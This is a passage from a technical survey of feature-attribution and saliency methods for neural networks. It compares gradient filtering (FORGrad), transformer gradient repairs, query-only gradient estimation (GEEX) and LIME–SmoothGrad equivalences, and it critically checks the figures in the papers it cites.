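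The gradient of this classifier is (1, −0.8), so it gives x₂ almost as much weight as x₁. Occlusion also gives x₂ a score, because replacing x₂ changes the output. Clark and colleagues count this as an error, since people tend to assume that a highlighted feature is related to the answer. But the model does use x₂, so a map that gave it no weight would be unfaithful by the usual definition. The test measures whether a map picks out features that are informative about the class, so a method that describes the model accurately can fail it. More access to the model would not help, because whether a feature is informative about the class depends on the data.

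The same disagreement affects a larger benchmark, XAI-TRIS, in which models classify T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images of 8 × 8 pixels. The correct saliency map highlights only the block. In earlier work, popular saliency methods did not consistently produce such maps and sometimes performed worse than edge detectors. The methods do worse when neighbouring background pixels are correlated, which turns some of those pixels into suppressors.

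Clark and colleagues tested whether whitening the images would help. Whitening transforms the data so that the features are no longer correlated. They tried five techniques (one of which removes only part of the correlation) with 16 saliency methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. Three techniques brought the average scores almost up to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied greatly between saliency methods and models. In the two-feature case, only partial regression removed the weight on x₂, although it was one of the two weaker techniques on the images. Whitening also requires training a new model on the transformed data, so it can't correct the explanation of a model already in use.

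### Networks that compute a known formula

The remaining disagreement is about how much credit each feature should get. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained small networks to compute, without error, formulas of three to ten true-or-false variables. The networks had 12 inputs, so some never affected the output.

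Their standard is the degree of responsibility,

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that one must change before this variable alone decides the output. A variable that can never decide it gets 0. If the formula is "x₁ or x₂" and both are true, changing x₁ has no effect until x₂ has become false, so each has a responsibility of ½. For "x₁ and x₂", each has a responsibility of 1.

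The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each method's scores and these values for formulas of ten variables. Zero is a perfect match.

| Method | Access | Formulas with "and" and "or" | Formulas that also use "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | Black-box | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | White-box | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.075 | 0.105 |
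| Plain gradient | White-box | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | Black-box | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | Black-box | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Gradient times input | White-box | 0.487 | 0.342 |

The best method is black-box, but so are two of the three worst. B-ReX, the researchers' own method, estimates responsibility by masking groups of variables and observing the output, so it has the same advantage here that RISE has on insertion scores. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that Shapley values do badly because they assume that contributions add up, which fails for "exclusive or", where the effect of one variable depends on the other.

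Part of the gap, though, comes from a difference in definition. For the formula "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" with all three true, the responsibilities are 1, ½ and ½, or ½, ¼ and ¼ when scaled to sum to 1. The exact Shapley values, with "false" as the baseline, are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. Both describe the formula correctly, but the Shapley values would score lower when judged against the responsibilities.

The ranking also changed under an older standard, which requires only that the top-ranked variables be exactly the relevant ones. On "(x₁ exclusive-or x₂) and (x₃ exclusive-or x₄)", the plain gradient met it for 77% of inputs, DeepLIFT for 73%, B-ReX for 64% and Shapley values for 54%.

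## Why gradients of image networks are noisy and how far filtering helps

Gradient maps of image networks are speckled, which may be one reason white-box methods often score below RISE. Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the speckle to the steps where a network shrinks the image, and designed a filter to remove it.

They first measured the speckle with a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are detail that changes from pixel to pixel. For each saliency method, they averaged the strength of each frequency over 1,000 maps and all directions in the image, then fitted a straight line to the results. A steep downward slope indicates a smooth map, and a slope near zero indicates a speckled one. White-box maps contained more high-frequency detail than black-box maps, with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++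 in between.

### The checkerboard from pooling and striding

Max-pooling divides an activation map into small squares, usually 2 × 2 cells, and keeps only the largest number in each. In the backward pass, the cell that held that number receives the square's whole gradient and the other three receive zero. Average-pooling gives each cell a quarter of the gradient. If the incoming gradient is 1 everywhere, max-pooling produces ones scattered among zeros, while average-pooling produces ¼ in every cell.

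Striding, or moving a filter more than one pixel at a time, also leaves a pattern in the gradient. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers half the pixels once and the other half twice, and those covered twice collect more gradient.

Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient back through ResNet-50 layer by layer. Its high-frequency content jumped wherever the network shrinks the image and stayed fairly level in between. An untrained ResNet-50 had much the same profile, so the jumps come from the architecture, not from training. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling made the checkerboard pattern in the gradient fade. VGG16 gave similar results. Max-pooling with a stride of 1, which hardly shrinks the image, added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, but a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2.

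This is good evidence about where the checkerboard comes from, but it doesn't show that the pattern is wrong. For a tiny change, the output of max-pooling depends only on the largest cell. The gradient becomes misleading when a change makes another cell the largest, as often happens when a patch of the image is hidden.

A further experiment tested whether the high frequencies carry useful information. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change ε through

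f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x).

Muzellec and colleagues removed more and more of the gradient's high frequencies and measured how much worse it became at predicting how the network's output changes when the image changes. Even heavily filtered gradients did almost as well as the original, and clearly better than gradients they had shuffled, set to zero or replaced with random numbers. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise, but this depends on which image changes they tested. If every pixel brightens by the same amount, for example, the prediction uses only the gradient's average. The filter leaves that average intact, so such a test can't show whether the high frequencies are informative.

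### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) described a different kind of irregularity in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, an older study of why very deep networks are hard to train. They built ReLU networks with random weights and single-number inputs, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input barely helped predict the gradient at the next.

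This happens because different inputs activate different neurons. Suppose each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and half of those are also active for a second input. The two inputs then share 1/2ᴸ of their active paths through L layers. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients shrinks at the same rate, to about one in 17 million for 24 layers. Skip connections slow the decline. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, they leave a correlation of roughly 1/√L, or 0.1 for 100 layers.

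Shattering describes how the gradient changes from one input to another, whereas the checkerboard is a pattern across the pixels of a single map. Shattering also grows with depth, but replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made gradients smoother without changing the depth, so shattering alone can't explain that result. The proofs cover only networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

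*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) offers a more general reason for noisy gradients, which is that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation in any function. Consider

f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x).

In the function sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), the second term adds ripples only a hundredth as high as the main wave. But the gradient is cos(x) + cos(100x), in which the ripples are as large as the wave. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would remove almost all of the ripples and keep 99.9% of the wave.

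SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed function, whose output for each input is the network's mean output over noisy copies of that input. SmoothGrad therefore explains this substitute function rather than the network itself. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly notes that only the plain gradient reflects all of the network's variation, without the filtering that a substitute introduces.

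### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues call their filter FORGrad, short for "Fourier reparation of the gradients". It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and take its Fourier transform.
2. Set every frequency above a cut-off σ* to zero and transform the result back into a picture.
3. Use the filtered gradient wherever the saliency method would have used the original. Integrated Gradients, for example, filters the gradient at every point on its line.

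The researchers chose the cut-off separately for each pair of network and method. They tried values from 224, which removes nothing, down to almost zero, and kept the one with the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. They then measured the results on another 1,280 photographs. For gradient times input on ResNet-50, the best cut-off was 10, which leaves only broad patches. The table shows the insertion-minus-deletion score before and after filtering, with missing pixels replaced by zeros except in the third column.

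| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, noise baseline | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.17 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.15 → 0.22 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.28 → 0.32 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
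| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.20 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.16 → 0.20 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| RISE, for comparison | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

(For filtered gradient times input with a noise baseline, the paper prints 0.35, but its insertion score of 0.33 and deletion score of 0.11 give 0.22.)

On ResNet-50, filtering brings SmoothGrad close to RISE at less than a tenth of the computing time, but no filtered method overtakes RISE. The gains for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients nearly disappear when noise replaces the missing pixels. The average gain across the seven white-box methods is 0.06 on ResNet-50, 0.05 on ConvNeXt and 0.02 on ViT. Muzellec and colleagues expected the smaller gain on ViT because transformers have no max-pooling. But on ViT too, the plain gradient scores only half as much as RISE, so the checkerboard can't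 be the only reason gradients do badly.

The drop for Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt is odd. If filtering doesn't help, the procedure should choose a cut-off of 224 and leave the score unchanged.

Choosing the cut-off on separate photographs prevents it from overfitting to the test images, but the filter is still tuned to the score the table reports. RISE also has settings, such as its grid size, that someone could tune the same way.

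### A second group's results

Møller and colleagues also tested FORGrad and found smaller gains. They present the results as scores for ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores match their averages over four networks rather than the ResNet-50 scores they give elsewhere in the paper.

| Method | Unfiltered, as presented | Filtered | Unfiltered on ResNet-50, from the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
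| Plain gradient | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.396 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.407 | 0.397 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.389 |

The filtered scores are probably also four-network averages, in which case the gains are 0.014, 0.033 and 0.011. If they were for ResNet-50, filtering would have made the plain gradient and Grad-SHAP clearly worse, which would contradict the paper's conclusion that filtering helps. But Ra-NEM's score in the same comparison comes from ResNet-50, where it scored well above its four-network average, so the comparison exaggerates its lead over the filtered methods.

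The second group averaged over four networks, so its results should be compared with the original study's average over three networks, where the plain gradient gained 0.06 and Integrated Gradients gained 0.02. The second group found a larger gain for Integrated Gradients and a much smaller one for the plain gradient. The two groups used different networks and baselines, which may explain part of the difference.

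### Repairs for transformers

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) identifies a different fault in the gradients of transformers. In a ReLU network, the sum of gradient times input and gradient times bias equals the output. Transformers break this rule because they multiply and divide activations by one another. For f(x) = x·x, gradient times input is 2x², which is twice the output.

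Division can have the opposite effect. Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, subtracts the mean from a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the result, so gradient times activation sums to almost exactly zero across the group, even though the rest of the network depends on those activations.

LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the network's outputs stay the same. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, along with the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Where two branches are multiplied together, it halves the gradient of each, so x·x gets a score of x². These changes require no extra computation.

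Mehri and colleagues tested the repair on seven transformers by removing parts of each image, starting with the top-ranked, and measuring how much the network's accuracy fell, so higher scores are better. Gradient times input rose from 30.7 to 45.1, while random maps scored 25.4. FullGrad+, which adds up gradient-times-input scores from every layer, rose from 40.6 to 64.2. On one network, leaving out the repair to layer normalisation lowered the repaired FullGrad+ score from 71.7 to 49.9, compared with 48.0 with no repair at all. Gradient times input got worse on a set of medical X-rays, falling from 25.5 to 21.6, although the researchers describe the improvement as universal.

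These gains are larger than FORGrad's on ViT, although the scores aren't directly comparable. The gains don't come from blurring the gradient. But the repaired gradient is no longer the true one, because it treats the attention weights as fixed and so gives a patch no credit for changing which other patches the network uses. The repair keeps both positive and negative contributions, so the proof that non-negative backward rules lose information about the class doesn't apply to it.

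Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, combine a similar repair with smoothing. They write each layer as an operation L(X) applied to its input X, where the operation itself depends on the input. The derivative then has two parts:

derivative = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) applied to X.

DAVE drops the second part, which can magnify small disturbances. It then computes a map for each of 50 copies of the image, with slight noise and rotations of up to 20 degrees, rotates the maps back, and averages them. ViT's square patches leave a grid in the gradient that doesn't rotate with the image, so the averaging blurs out the grid and keeps whatever rotates with the object.

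On ViT-B/16, the highest-scoring point of the map fell in the correct region for 60% of images with DAVE, 58% with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers, 40% with Integrated Gradients and 33% with gradient times input. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the grid patterns contribute to the network's behaviour, but remove them because the patterns are much the same for every image and so explain little about any one prediction. That is reasonable for explaining why a particular photograph got its label, but it makes the map a less complete description of the network. Neither *DAVE* nor *LibraGrad* compares its method with black-box ones such as RISE.

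### More faithful or merely smoother

Smoothness alone does not produce a good insertion-minus-deletion score. When Muzellec and colleagues tested random maps, smooth blobs scored −0.018 and scattered pixels scored 0.041. But a randomly placed blob is a poor model of a filtered gradient, because the plain gradient already puts many of its high scores near the object. Filtering gathers those scores into patches, so an insertion test restores recognisable pieces of the object sooner.

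The separate insertion and deletion scores fit this explanation. With the noise baseline on ResNet-50, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion got worse for five of the seven methods and better only for Integrated Gradients. The HSIC paper reports the same trade-off between coarse and fine grids. If filtering had only removed errors, both scores should have improved.

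Muzellec and colleagues also ran a statistical test across methods and networks. The Bayes factor for a change in insertion was 11.3, which they count as strong evidence. For deletion it was 1.8, below the 5 they require for substantial evidence.

μFidelity hardly changed after filtering. The researchers attribute this to its bias towards speckled maps, which their random maps support. They also found that the cut-off with the best μFidelity often differed from the one with the best insertion-minus-deletion score. A frequency can therefore count as noise on one score and as information on another.

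Whether filtering helps also depends on the size of the change to the image. The unfiltered gradient measures the effect of a tiny change by definition, and filtering can only remove part of it. Filtering would probably lower the score on the test that undoes tiny adversarial changes, where plain gradients did well. But the gradient's fine detail is a poor guide to the effect of hiding a whole region, so a filtered gradient may well be more faithful there.

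Some networks may also rely on fine detail that a low-pass filter removes. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) describes FAMPE, which collects gradients from altered copies of an image and can emphasise either the low or the high frequencies in those copies. Emphasising low frequencies gave the best insertion scores on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, but high frequencies worked better on Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T. These results don't directly contradict FORGrad, because the frequencies are those of the images rather than the gradient, but they make it less likely that high frequencies are mere noise in every network.

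FAMPE also shows the danger of tuning a method on the score used to judge it. One version uses a short insertion test to set the balance of frequencies for each image. Yavari and colleagues warn that a better insertion score is then not independent evidence of a better explanation, so they also checked the maps against boxes around the objects. On Inception-v3, the tuned version raised the insertion score from 0.532 to 0.554 compared with the method it builds on, but the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box dropped from 89% to 87%. Agreement with the boxes measures plausibility, so it can't show which map is more faithful either.

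A cleaner-looking map is also limited evidence of faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the image, adding broad shapes first and fine detail last. Its example maps are visibly less noisy. Completeness holds for any such path, so the new path changes only how the total attribution is divided among the pixels.

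Known-answer tests would be a better check, since most of them remove no pixels. The closest test Muzellec and colleagues ran was the one with random weights, and filtering did not change which methods passed it.

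## Recovering gradient explanations from queries alone

A user who can only query a model can still estimate its gradient, so for gradient-based explanations, internal access reduces the number of queries needed but doesn't provide anything that queries can't. Estimating gradients for photographs takes a very large number of queries, and several researchers have looked for ways to reduce that number.

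### The cost of a gradient

Finite differences are the most direct way to estimate a gradient. The user queries the model with the original image, raises one input value by a small amount h, queries again, and divides the change in output by h. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the full gradient takes 150,529 queries. With internal access, one backward pass gives the same gradient.

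A black-box user can use fewer queries by accepting a coarser map. If they divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid and change all the values in one patch together, they need only 50 queries, one for each patch and one for the original image. But each patch's score is then the sum of the gradients of its 3,072 values. Positive and negative gradients cancel in this sum, so a patch with strong gradients can score zero.

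Finite differences also need precise outputs. If slightly brightening a pixel raises the model's confidence by 0.00002 and the interface rounds to four decimal places, the estimated gradient is zero. A larger step h changes the output enough to show after rounding, but the estimate no longer measures the effect of a small change.

### Estimating a gradient from noise

Another option is to add random noise to every input value at once. Let ε be normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and let π(z|x) be the probability density of the noisy copy z = x + ε. The model's average output over such copies is

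J(x) = ∫ f(z) π(z|x) dz.

Only the density depends on x, so differentiating J doesn't require the gradient of f. The log-likelihood trick replaces ∇π with π ∇log π, which turns the integral back into an average:

∇J(x) = E[ f(z) ∇log π(z|x) ] = E[ f(x + ε) ε ] / σ².

The right-hand side contains only the model's outputs and noise that the user chose, so a user can estimate it by averaging over many queries. Suppose f(x) = 3x, x = 2 and σ = 1. A copy with ε = 1 gives an output of 9 and contributes 9 × 1 = 9. A copy with ε = −1 gives an output of 3 and contributes 3 × (−1) = −3. Their average is 3, the correct slope, although neither contribution is close to it. Cai and Wunder use such mirrored pairs to reduce the random variation.

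The formula gives the average gradient over the noisy copies, which SmoothGrad also converges to. Reducing σ brings this average closer to the plain gradient but requires more queries, because dividing by σ² magnifies the estimate's random errors.

Changing every pixel at once also means that each pixel's estimate picks up the effects of all the others. For a linear model with d input values, once the constant part of the output is subtracted, the cosine similarity between the true gradient and the estimate after n queries is about

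√( n / (n + d) ).

Cosine similarity is 1 for maps that are identical up to scale and about 0 for unrelated ones. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the similarity between the random-noise estimate and the true gradient is 0.08 after 1,000 queries and 0.25 after 10,000. It reaches only 0.71 after 150,529 queries, by which point finite differences would have recovered the gradient exactly. With random noise, however, the user can stop early and still have a rough map of the whole image.

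### GEEX

Cai and Wunder call their method GEEX, short for gradient-estimation-based explanation. An estimated gradient misses saturated features just as the true one does, so they estimate Integrated Gradients instead. Each query uses a random point on the straight line from the baseline x̄ to the image x, with α between 0 and 1, and adds noise to it:

score = (x − x̄) ⊙ (1/n) Σᵢ f( x̄ + αᵢ(x − x̄) + εᵢ ) εᵢ / σ².

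GEEX spreads thousands of queries along the line, one per point, whereas a simpler version would estimate the gradient carefully at a few points. Cai and Wunder show that where the model is nearly linear, information from neighbouring queries can be combined, so the method follows the line more closely without many queries at each point.

The scores also satisfy a completeness theorem, which states that their sum converges in probability to f(x) − f(x̄) as the number of queries grows. With few queries, the sum can be far from this value.

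The theorem needs a further condition, because the proof treats everything beyond the linear part of the model as averaging out to zero, which is true of squared terms but not cubed ones. For f(x) = x³, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the scores should add up to 1. As the number of queries grows, GEEX's total instead converges to 4 with σ = 1 and to 1.27 with σ = 0.3. The scores are complete for the noise-averaged function, which is close to the model only if the noise is small or the model has little curvature. Cai and Wunder set σ to 1.0 for small images and 0.3 for photographs in their experiments.

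The GEEX experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and ImageNet photographs, with 5,000 queries per explanation for every black-box method. The deletion test was scored by the average fall in the model's confidence as a share of its original value, so higher is better. Deleted pixels were replaced with either the baseline (black for the small images, a blurred copy for the photographs) or random noise.

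| Images | Replacement | GEEX | Integrated Gradients | RISE | Estimated gradient alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Baseline | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| Digits | Noise | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.370 |
| Clothing | Baseline | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.838 | 0.357 |
| Clothing | Noise | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.871 | 0.834 | 0.429 |
| Photographs | Baseline | 0.795 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.381 | 0.400 |
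| Photographs | Noise | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.729 | 0.743 |

GEEX beats RISE in all six tests and narrowly beats Integrated Gradients on the small images. However, those images have only 784 pixels, so finite differences would recover a full gradient in 785 queries, and 5,000 queries would be enough for gradients at six points on the line that Integrated Gradients averages over. The photographs are a harder test because each has 268,203 values, so 5,000 queries are less than 2% of what finite differences would need. GEEX scores below Integrated Gradients on the photographs, though the gap narrowed as Cai and Wunder increased the number of queries.

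The estimated gradient alone did slightly worse than a random order on the photographs. SmoothGrad with true gradients also did slightly worse than a random order when the baseline was the replacement, scoring 0.378. When noise was the replacement, it scored 0.856, well above the random order's 0.743. In that test, the true gradients contained useful information that the estimate from 5,000 queries did not recover.

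For the photographs, Cai and Wunder also blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This leaves fewer independent quantities to estimate, but it mixes each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours and breaks the proof's assumption that the noise is independent for each pixel. They accept this as a trade-off between usefulness and correctness. GEEX's lead over RISE may be partly due to the tests resembling the method, which moves images towards the baseline and adds normally distributed noise.

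### The likelihood-ratio method

In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use the same formula, which they call the likelihood-ratio method. They replace the true gradient in existing white-box methods with the estimated one. They correctly state in a theorem that the average of the estimate equals the gradient averaged over noisy inputs, provided that the output times the noise density vanishes for very large noise.

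They compared true and estimated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows insertion-minus-deletion scores.

| Network | RISE | Plain gradient, true | Plain gradient, estimated | Integrated Gradients, true | Integrated Gradients, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.470 | 0.425 | 0.433 | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.473 | 0.456 | 0.464 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.472 | 0.457 | 0.465 | 0.516 | 0.546 |
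| ViT-B | 0.508 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.549 | 0.582 |

The estimated version scored higher than the true one every time, which is surprising because the estimates were poor. The comparison in the table used 1,000 noisy copies. In a separate check, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients was 0.078 with that many copies, 0.114 with 10,000 and 0.205 with 100,000.

Zhang and colleagues think the noise smooths the gradient, which makes it capture more robust features. Smoothing could explain an advantage if the map averaged infinitely many copies, but 1,000 copies leave a large random error, which should make the map more speckled. Whatever the reason, a higher score here can't mean the map is closer to the true gradient. The comparison with RISE may also be uneven, because RISE used 8,000 queries, while Integrated Gradients used 50 points on its line, which would take 50,000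 queries at 1,000 copies per point.

To reduce the random error, Zhang and colleagues also tried adding noise to only one block of the image at a time. With blocks a tenth of the image's size, the similarity rose to 0.385. Their proof that blocks reduce the error assumes the same number of noisy copies for each pixel, so blocks of this size need ten times as many queries in total. With the same total number of queries, their variance formula gives blocks no advantage. Blocks may still help in practice, because most of the image stays intact and the model responds more normally.

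The method needs a number to differentiate, which some models don't provide. To explain GPT-Vision, which answers in text, Zhang and colleagues used an openly available model to measure how similar its answer was to the correct one. In one example, GPT-Vision wrongly identified the slower of two cars, and the map highlighted the car GPT-Vision had chosen and almost nothing of the other. The map is plausible, but nobody tested whether it was faithful, and it also depends on how the second model measures similarity.

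### Equivalent methods with different access

LIME and SmoothGrad look very different. LIME fits a line to outputs, and SmoothGrad averages gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that a simplified LIME, which they call C-LIME, gives the same scores as SmoothGrad on average. C-LIME adds normally distributed noise to the input, queries the model on the noisy copies, and fits a linear formula by least squares. The scores of both methods are

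cov(a, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov is its covariance with the output, feature by feature. This is the usual formula for the slope of a fitted line. It also equals the likelihood-ratio formula. For the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, SmoothGrad gave 0.16 at x = 2 with σ = 1. A black-box user who queried enough noisy copies and fitted a line to the outputs would also get 0.16.

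The result requires continuous features, the same noise for both methods and a linear fit without a complexity penalty. It doesn't cover ordinary LIME, which switches superpixels on and off. Agarwal and colleagues state it for any function, but it fails for functions with jumps, such as decision trees. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns zero, while a line fitted to the tree's outputs can still have a slope.

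Agarwal and colleagues also prove that a number of samples proportional to ln d is enough for SmoothGrad, where d is the number of input features, while their bound for C-LIME grows with d ln d. Neither bound shows how many samples are necessary, but the difference makes sense because one gradient contains d numbers and one query returns a single number. In their experiments, the methods agreed closely after about 100 samples, but the models had at most 15 features.

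*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the idea to eight methods. Each approximates the model with a linear function over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they choose the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how badly the linear function fits.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
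| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Input plus normal noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line nearest the input | Gradients |
| LIME | Random masks, mostly close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
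| Occlusion | One feature hidden at a time | Drops in output |

The equivalences assume a linear approximation and a baseline of zero, and those for LIME and KernelSHAP hold on average over many samples. Han and colleagues checked them on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. When they replaced low-ranked features with zero, the methods that best identified unimportant features were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. Picard and colleagues derived the same split for linear models.

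Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function can achieve. In the levelling-off example, the gradient at x = 2 gives a flat line at 1, which is exact for every x above 1 but off by 1 at x = 0. Every straight line is off by at least ¼ somewhere between 0 and 2. The theorem applies whether the explanation comes from gradients or queries.

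*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* does not settle how useful a good local fit is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that without assumptions about how simple or robust the model is, common local explanations reveal nothing about its decision function beyond the prediction itself. Even an exact gradient describes the model only at one point, and without such assumptions the model could behave in any way a short distance away.

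White-box and black-box explanations also agree less as networks become more complex. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) prove that for a linear model, LIME's score for a superpixel equals the sum, over its pixels, of the gradient times the pixel's difference from the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the same sum. For other models, they measured the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, the average overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.35 for Inception v3, or about two or three shared superpixels out of five. Chance would give about 0.05. LIME used 1,000 queries per image, and Integrated Gradients used 20 gradients.

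### What queries cannot recover

An attribution method has *implementation invariance* if it gives the same map for any two networks that return the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. Han and colleagues credit Sundararajan and colleagues with identifying this property in 2017. Any method that uses only outputs has it, and Cai and Wunder prove that GEEX does. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients have it too, because a function's derivatives don't depend on how a network computes the function.

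Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't always have it. Suppose network A simply outputs x₁, while network B outputs

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

For nonnegative inputs, such as ordinary pixel values, both networks output x₁. For the input (1, 1), the two neurons in network B have activations of 2 and 1. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, so it passes all the relevance to the neuron with activation 2, which divides it equally between x₁ and x₂. The map is (½, ½) for network B and (1, 0) for network A. The gradient is (1, 0) for both.

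Grad-CAM can also give different maps for equivalent networks. Suppose two networks each have one activation map for a row of four pixels and output the average of its cells. Network C copies each pixel into the cell above it. Network D does the same but shifts each value one cell to the right, with the last wrapping round to the first cell. Moving the values doesn't change their average, so the two networks always give the same output. For the input (4, 0, 0, 0), Grad-CAM returns (1, 0, 0, 0) for network C and (0, 1, 0, 0) for network D. The map for network D highlights a blank pixel because Grad-CAM attributes each cell's activation to the part of the image beneath it.

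Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the map is for. In network D, Grad-CAM points to the wrong pixel, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know which part of the image mattered. The map for network B is more defensible because the network does use x₂, then cancels its effect. A map of the function should give x₂ zero, since changing it never changes the output, but if an engineer switched off the neuron that computes ReLU(x₂), the output would become x₁ + x₂. Network A has no such neuron, and no number of queries could reveal the difference. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have every property in a small set of reasonable ones, so users have to choose which properties matter for their purpose.

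Scores based on inputs and outputs can't reward this kind of information. Deletion, insertion, μFidelity and infidelity all use only a map and the model's outputs for altered inputs, so any given map gets the same score on networks A and B. Setting x₂ to zero leaves both outputs unchanged, but the map (½, ½) predicts a drop of ½. μFidelity and infidelity can therefore penalise this map on both networks, even though it reflects something that happens inside network B.

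The best map on such a score therefore depends only on the function, and a black-box user with unlimited queries could in principle find it. If a white-box method scores higher, it may have found a good map with less computation, or its definition of importance may suit the test better, but its advantage can't come from internal differences that never affect the output. The same is true of known-answer tests in which the correct map marks the inputs that can change the output.

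A test can reward knowledge of a model's internals only if it changes them, for example by switching off a neuron and checking whether the explanation predicted the effect. The test with random weights changes the internals but doesn't check such predictions.

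## Comparisons on language models

A news article has only a few dozen sentences, while a photograph has about 50,000 pixels. A black-box method that scores sentences can therefore work with about 30 queries, whereas RISE needs thousands for an image. But text also creates new difficulties for both white-box and black-box methods.

### What changes with text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number has its own gradient, so researchers have to combine the gradients into one score per token, and the score depends on how they do it. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 0.5) and its gradient is (0.2, −0.4). The absolute values of the gradient add up to 0.6, but gradient times input gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Neither score describes a change that a user could make, because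 a slightly altered embedding usually matches no token.

Perturbation methods make real changes to the text, but they have no neutral way to remove a word. They can delete it, replace it with a blank or a special mask token, or stop the model from processing it. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, and then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

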